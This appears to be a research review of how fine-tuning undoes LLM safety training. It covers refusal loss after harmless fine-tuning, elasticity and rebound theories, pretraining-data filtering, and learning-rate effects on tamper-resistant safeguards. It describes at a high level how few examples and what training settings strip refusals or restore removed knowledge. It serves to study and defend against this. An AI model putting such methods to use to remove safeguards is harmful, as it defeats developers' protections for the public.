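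## How easily alignment training is undone

Reversal is the return of earlier behaviour after further training. How hard it is depends on how many training steps, how much data and what learning rate it takes. Suppose two models refuse the same requests, but when both are trained further at the same learning rate, one starts complying after 20 steps and the other after 10,000. A test of their behaviour before this further training would show no difference between them.

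Further training reverses alignment when it removes behaviors such as refusals but leaves the model's other abilities largely intact. If the model loses its arithmetic along with its refusals, the training has damaged it in general, and the lost refusals are weak evidence about alignment. A model can also start answering harmful requests again without returning to its base state, while its weights and most of its outputs stay close to those of the aligned model.

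Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned instruct models on 100 harmless examples, which took about 25 updates with full fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2%, 75.4% | 68.6%, 55.0% |
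| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2%, 2.4% | 68.6%, 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3%, 63.6% | 74.3%, 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3%, 4.5% | 74.3%, 74.2% |

Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's general knowledge score by 13.6 points, so some of its lost safety is probably general damage. Qwen's score fell by less than five points, so its lost safety is harder to attribute to general damage. With LoRA, training on the same 100 examples did not measurably reduce either model's safety, although after 5,000 examples Llama answered 44.8% of the harmful requests. LoRA's best learning rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and these runs used only four times the rate, so they were relatively gentle. The common claim that 100 harmless examples can remove safety training therefore depends partly on aggressive training settings.

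### How safety falls as the model moves

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* found that safety scores fall as KL from the safety-trained model grows, and also measured how far ordinary fine-tuning tends to move a model. Across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, training length and method on a Mistral model, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the safety-trained model. Beyond 0.3, helpfulness collapsed too, so a developer would probably discard the result. The practical concern is therefore the range below 0.3, where a model can lose safety and still seem useful. Even 0.3 nats per token isn't a small distance for a whole response, since it adds up to 60 nats over 200 tokens.

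Safety seems to hold up under a certain amount of drift in the weights and then fail quickly, rather than declining in proportion to the drift. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned a copy of a model on harmful answers and used the resulting weight change to define a "danger" direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked its movement along that direction. As the movement grew from 0 to about 6, a safety score fell from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1.

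The direction may be less specific to harm than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues found it through supervised fine-tuning, so any other supervised run could move the weights partly along it for reasons unrelated to harm. But moving the weights along it steadily lowered safety, so it isn't arbitrary.

Single measurements of safety are noisy. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same fine-tuning runs with five random seeds and tested each model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Results also varied between repeated tests of the same model when it sampled its responses at random, generally more so after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced safety for every combination of model and dataset,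 so the effect is not in doubt, but a difference of a few points between two single runs is very little evidence of a real difference in safety.

### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason why alignment might be easy to reverse. It argues that language models are elastic, meaning that later training tends to return them to the distribution they learned in pretraining, because the pretraining set is much larger than the alignment set.

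Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. A model that gives a token probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means a shorter code. They represent the possible responses as a tree of binary choices and assume that a model can capture only the upper layers, with larger models capturing more layers. When a model compresses several datasets together, each dataset influences the combined probabilities in proportion to its size.

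Now take a large pretraining set D₁, an alignment set D₂ and a much smaller third set D₃. If D₁ is k times as large as D₂, the theorem gives

rate of change for D₂ ≈ k · rate of change for D₁

up to a constant factor, where each rate measures how quickly compression of that dataset gets worse as D₃ grows. With k at 1,000, the model would lose its fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are common and most are rare.

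A simpler calculation shows where such a ratio can come from. Joint training on two datasets settles where their gradients, weighted by size, cancel:

|D₁| · ∇L₁ + |D₂| · ∇L₂ = 0

From that point, a small change to the model that raises the alignment loss by 1 lowers the pretraining loss by only 1/k. In the theorem, the fit to both datasets gets worse, but the inverse relation to dataset size is the same.

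The first of their two main experiments tests for resistance to alignment. The team divided one epoch of SFT into three parts and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones (backward). Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two losses come from different text, so the gap may only reflect that one set of responses is easier to predict. Every checkpoint had also been through some SFT, so none of the comparisons tested a return to the base model.

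In the other experiment, which tests for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training began the second stage with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. If only a model's current score mattered, a model that started higher could never end up below another given the same training. The longer positive training must therefore have changed something else. One possibility is that it made the models more familiar with the material. Positive and negative film reviews share a subject and a style, so a model that has seen more of one kind may learn the other more quickly.

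### Does a larger dataset keep pulling?

The theorem applies to a model trained on all the datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence. Each update during later fine-tuning uses a gradient computed only from the new data, so the size of the pretraining set cannot by itself pull the model back toward its pretrained state.

Training on the pretraining and alignment data together would give very different results from real alignment training. Suppose the responses to some request are refusals 1% of the time in the pretraining data and 99% of the time in the alignment data, and there is a thousand times as much pretraining data. A model that fitted the combined data would refuse only about 1.1% of the time. Real assistants almost always refuse such requests, because SFT fits the alignment data without averaging it with the pretraining data.

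Pretraining can still influence reversal through the weights it produces. Ji and colleagues found that rebound was greater in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on more tokens (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion). They read both results as support for elasticity, a pull toward the pretrained distribution. But heavily pretrained small models are also more sensitive to any change in their weights, which could explain the TinyLlama result without elasticity.

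Researchers can test whether fine-tuning pulls an aligned model back toward its pretrained state by measuring the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from both the pretrained and the aligned model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples chosen either by gradient size or at random. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model answered 2.1% of harmful requests and the Llama model 3.2%.

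| Model and examples chosen | KL from pretrained model | KL from aligned model | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

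Within each model, the runs that lost more safety ended closer to the pretrained distribution, as elasticity predicts. But every Llama run stayed much closer to the aligned model than to the pretrained one, so a model can lose a good deal of safety without coming near its pretrained state.

A model may also move toward its pretrained version simply because it learns to be brief, without any general tendency to revert. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with short answers, while aligned models tend to write at length. They also tested whether large gradients pointed back toward the pretrained weights, and found modest correlations of between 0.18 and 0.41 in parts of the last layer and no effect in the middle layers.

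Guo and colleagues argue that the models they fine-tuned kept most of what safety training had taught them. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. In a Llama model with extra safety training, starting the answer with an apology also lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, without changing any weights. The effect of the apology is weak evidence that safety training survived, because it works on base models too. The quick recovery is stronger evidence, but it needs to be compared with how quickly a model first learns to refuse.

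### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound by deriving how one small SFT step changes an alignment score S, which they define as the probability that a model gives an aligned response. Their explanation doesn't use the size of the pretraining set.

Huang and colleagues split the SFT update described earlier, q − π, in two. The effect on alignment of q, a response's share of the training data, is the driving force, and the effect of −π, which reflects the model's current probabilities, is the rebound force. In the simplest case, where learning about one token doesn't affect any other, the rebound force at a single token is

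−S · Σ π₊(i)² + (1 − S) · Σ π₋(i)²

Here π₊ is the distribution of the next token among aligned responses, and π₋ is the distribution among the rest. Each sum of squares is large when a few tokens have most of the probability.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its harmful answers have 100 equally likely opening tokens. The rebound force is −0.90 if every refusal opens with the same token, but only −0.09 if refusals have ten equally likely opening tokens. The theory predicts that alignment training on varied responses should be harder to reverse than training on a fixed template.

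The rebound force pushes against whichever outcome the model is currently more likely to produce, rather than toward the pretrained model, so it should also make harmful behaviour unstable. Huang and colleagues found that models they had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data, and that models trained for safety became unsafe just as readily when trained on harmful data. In both cases the score returned to about its original level, however long the first stage of training had lasted.

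The name "force" can mislead, because rebound is only one half of an ordinary SFT update. If the training data matches what the model already writes, q equals π and the two halves cancel. This fits another result from Fraser and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on its own answers to harmless questions was far less harmful than one fine-tuned on human-written answers to the same questions.

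To test the prediction about variety, Huang and colleagues gave models safety data with four levels of diversity. At the same safety score, models trained on narrower data lost safety faster in later fine-tuning. This held both for harmful data and for Alpaca, a set of general instructions that they used as neutral data. But every model had already trained on Alpaca in a warm-up stage, so some of the loss may have come from returning to familiar data. The theory covers only SFT and assumes that the way one example affects another stays fairly stable. The team also could not measure the two forces directly in a large model.

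### A curved path into sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why harmless training can reduce safety. It argues that curvature can bend the training path into the directions in the weights that safety depends on, even when the path starts at right angles to them. Without this bending, if there are only a few such directions, an unrelated task should almost never push along them.

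For small t, where t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, gradient descent moves the weights by about

−t · g + (t²/2) · H · g

where g is the gradient of the new task at the start and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. If g has no component along the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. The second can still have one, and it grows with t². The loss of alignment is roughly quadratic in the distance moved along sensitive directions, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training would then multiply the loss by 16, compared with four if the gradient had pointed along those directions from the start.

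The result requires that sensitivity be concentrated in a few directions, that the initial gradient nearly avoid them, and that the curvature of the new task bend the path toward them. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable under these conditions, but the third condition already assumes the bend that causes the loss. They did not measure this bend, because the calculation requires too much computation for a large model. The law also holds only near the start of training and assumes that the aligned model is already optimal for the behaviour in question.

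Their experiments test a related claim. They multiplied each model's weight change by an estimate of curvature on safe responses to score how far the model moved in sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from those that damaged safety, with one clear exception among seven. With LoRA, there was no clear relation. Because the score uses the final weight change, even the full fine-tuning results don't show that the path bent or that the loss grew with the fourth power of t.

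Guo and colleagues found indirect evidence that avoiding harmful directions at the start of fine-tuning isn't enough to preserve alignment. They selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients were least like those from harmful data. Llama models fine-tuned on these examples still answered 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. General damage to the models from large training steps would also explain these results.

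They also found that extra safety training lowered curvature on refusals about 100-fold in most layers, and that harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11-fold in the last layer. But their measure squares the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, and that gradient shrinks as refusals become more likely. For a single token, raising the probability from 50% to 99% shrinks the squared gradient with respect to that token's logit by a factor of 2,500. So the curvature may mostly reflect how confidently the model refuses, without explaining why it stops refusing.

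In the same study, copying the last layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal over compliance. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would have nearly the same effect wherever the damage was.

### Comparing models that behave alike

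If alignment training is easy to undo because it moves a model only slightly from its pretrained state, then among models that behave the same, the training should be harder to undo in those that moved further. Few experiments test this directly. Most compare different amounts or kinds of training, which affect other things besides how far the model moves.

Guo and colleagues trained models on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. Both amounts reduced harmful answers to zero on their benchmark. The table shows the rates of harmful answers after full fine-tuning on 100 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, both harmless datasets.

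| Model and harmless dataset | After 256 safety examples | After 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 79.6% | 67.8% |

More safety training helped in every row, but the gains were small given that it used about 40 times as many examples, and the smaller differences could be noise. A rate of zero also doesn't measure how firmly a model refuses, so the models with more training may have started further from complying.

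Huang and colleagues controlled for behaviour more carefully by training models toward a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversing it, and choosing checkpoints with scores close to the original. When retrained on the first dataset, the models with longer initial training regained the behaviour faster. This held for safety, film-review sentiment and broad misbehaviour. A model can therefore seem to have lost a behaviour and still recover it quickly, which is useful for safety if the behaviour is refusal but worrying if it is something developers have tried to remove. Elasticity doesn't explain the difference in speed, since the matched models were about equally close to their original scores.

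Training can also aim for durability. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* introduces a version of GRPO called FRPO, which tries to keep the reward high for every policy within a certain KL of the current one. The worst such policy has a familiar form. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−r/λ), where r is the reward, so it favours bad responses in the way that the optimum of RLHF favours good ones. FRPO therefore maximizes

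−λ · ln( average of exp(−r/λ) )

minus the usual KL penalty. A smaller λ puts more weight on rare failures. With λ at 0.2, a policy that always earns 0.9 scores 0.9. One that earns 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest has a higher average reward, 0.95, but scores only about 0.58. Later training could easily make its rare failures more common.

The clearest test measured how much mathematical ability a model kept after fine-tuning on code. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained with GRPO and the other with FRPO, each solved 73.0% of the problems in MATH-500. After the fine-tuning, they scored almost the same on coding (62.5% and 62.4%), but the GRPO model solved 42.3% of the math problems and the FRPO model solved 64.5%. Models that start with the same score and learn a new task equally well can therefore differ widely in how much they retain. FRPO also preserved more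 safety in Mistral and Qwen models during later training, without clearly reducing what they learned from it.

FRPO preserved the safety reward better when a weaker KL penalty let the model move further from its reference. This is the closest to direct evidence that more drift can make alignment more durable. But FRPO is designed to find robust policies, so more drift may not help ordinary RLHF.

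### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also filter the pretraining data before alignment training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. They scored at chance on these questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

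The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Before any further training, the two were about equally effective. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

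This comparison nearly holds behaviour fixed while changing the stage of the intervention. It doesn't isolate the effect of drift, though, because a post-trained model's weights may still contain the hidden knowledge, while a filtered model has to learn it for the first time. Filtering also wouldn't teach a model to refuse, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and dangerous information in the prompt at the same time.

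O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biological information near the end of pretraining. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. Filtering seems to have had a durable effect because the models lacked the knowledge, not just because the change was made early.

### Why the learning rate matters

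A safeguard can appear durable only because the test used a low learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many training steps models needed to reach 60% accuracy on a biology benchmark at several learning rates, stopping after 510 steps. ELM and RMU are post-training methods for removing knowledge, and TAR trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning.

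| Model | Steps at 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no safeguard | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | not tested | over 510 | 126 |

With TAR, accuracy was still only 31% after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁶, but the test may have ended before the weights could move far enough for relearning. The travel bound limits their movement to roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. That product was 0.00051 in this test, compared with 0.00066 when TAR failed after 66 steps at 10⁻⁵. Any claim that a safeguard survives a certain number of steps should state the learning rate and preferably report results for several rates.

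Filtering still gave the most durable result in the table, but 126 steps is far below the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported. Differences between the tests may explain much of the gap. O'Brien's team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of the benchmark, so they left out questions that models could answer without reading them. A model can raise its score on the standard version by learning how to guess, without learning much biology.

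Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone with full access to the weights and enough expertise can undo a broad class of safeguards that work only by slowing down training. They show that the effort required grows linearly with the size of the model.
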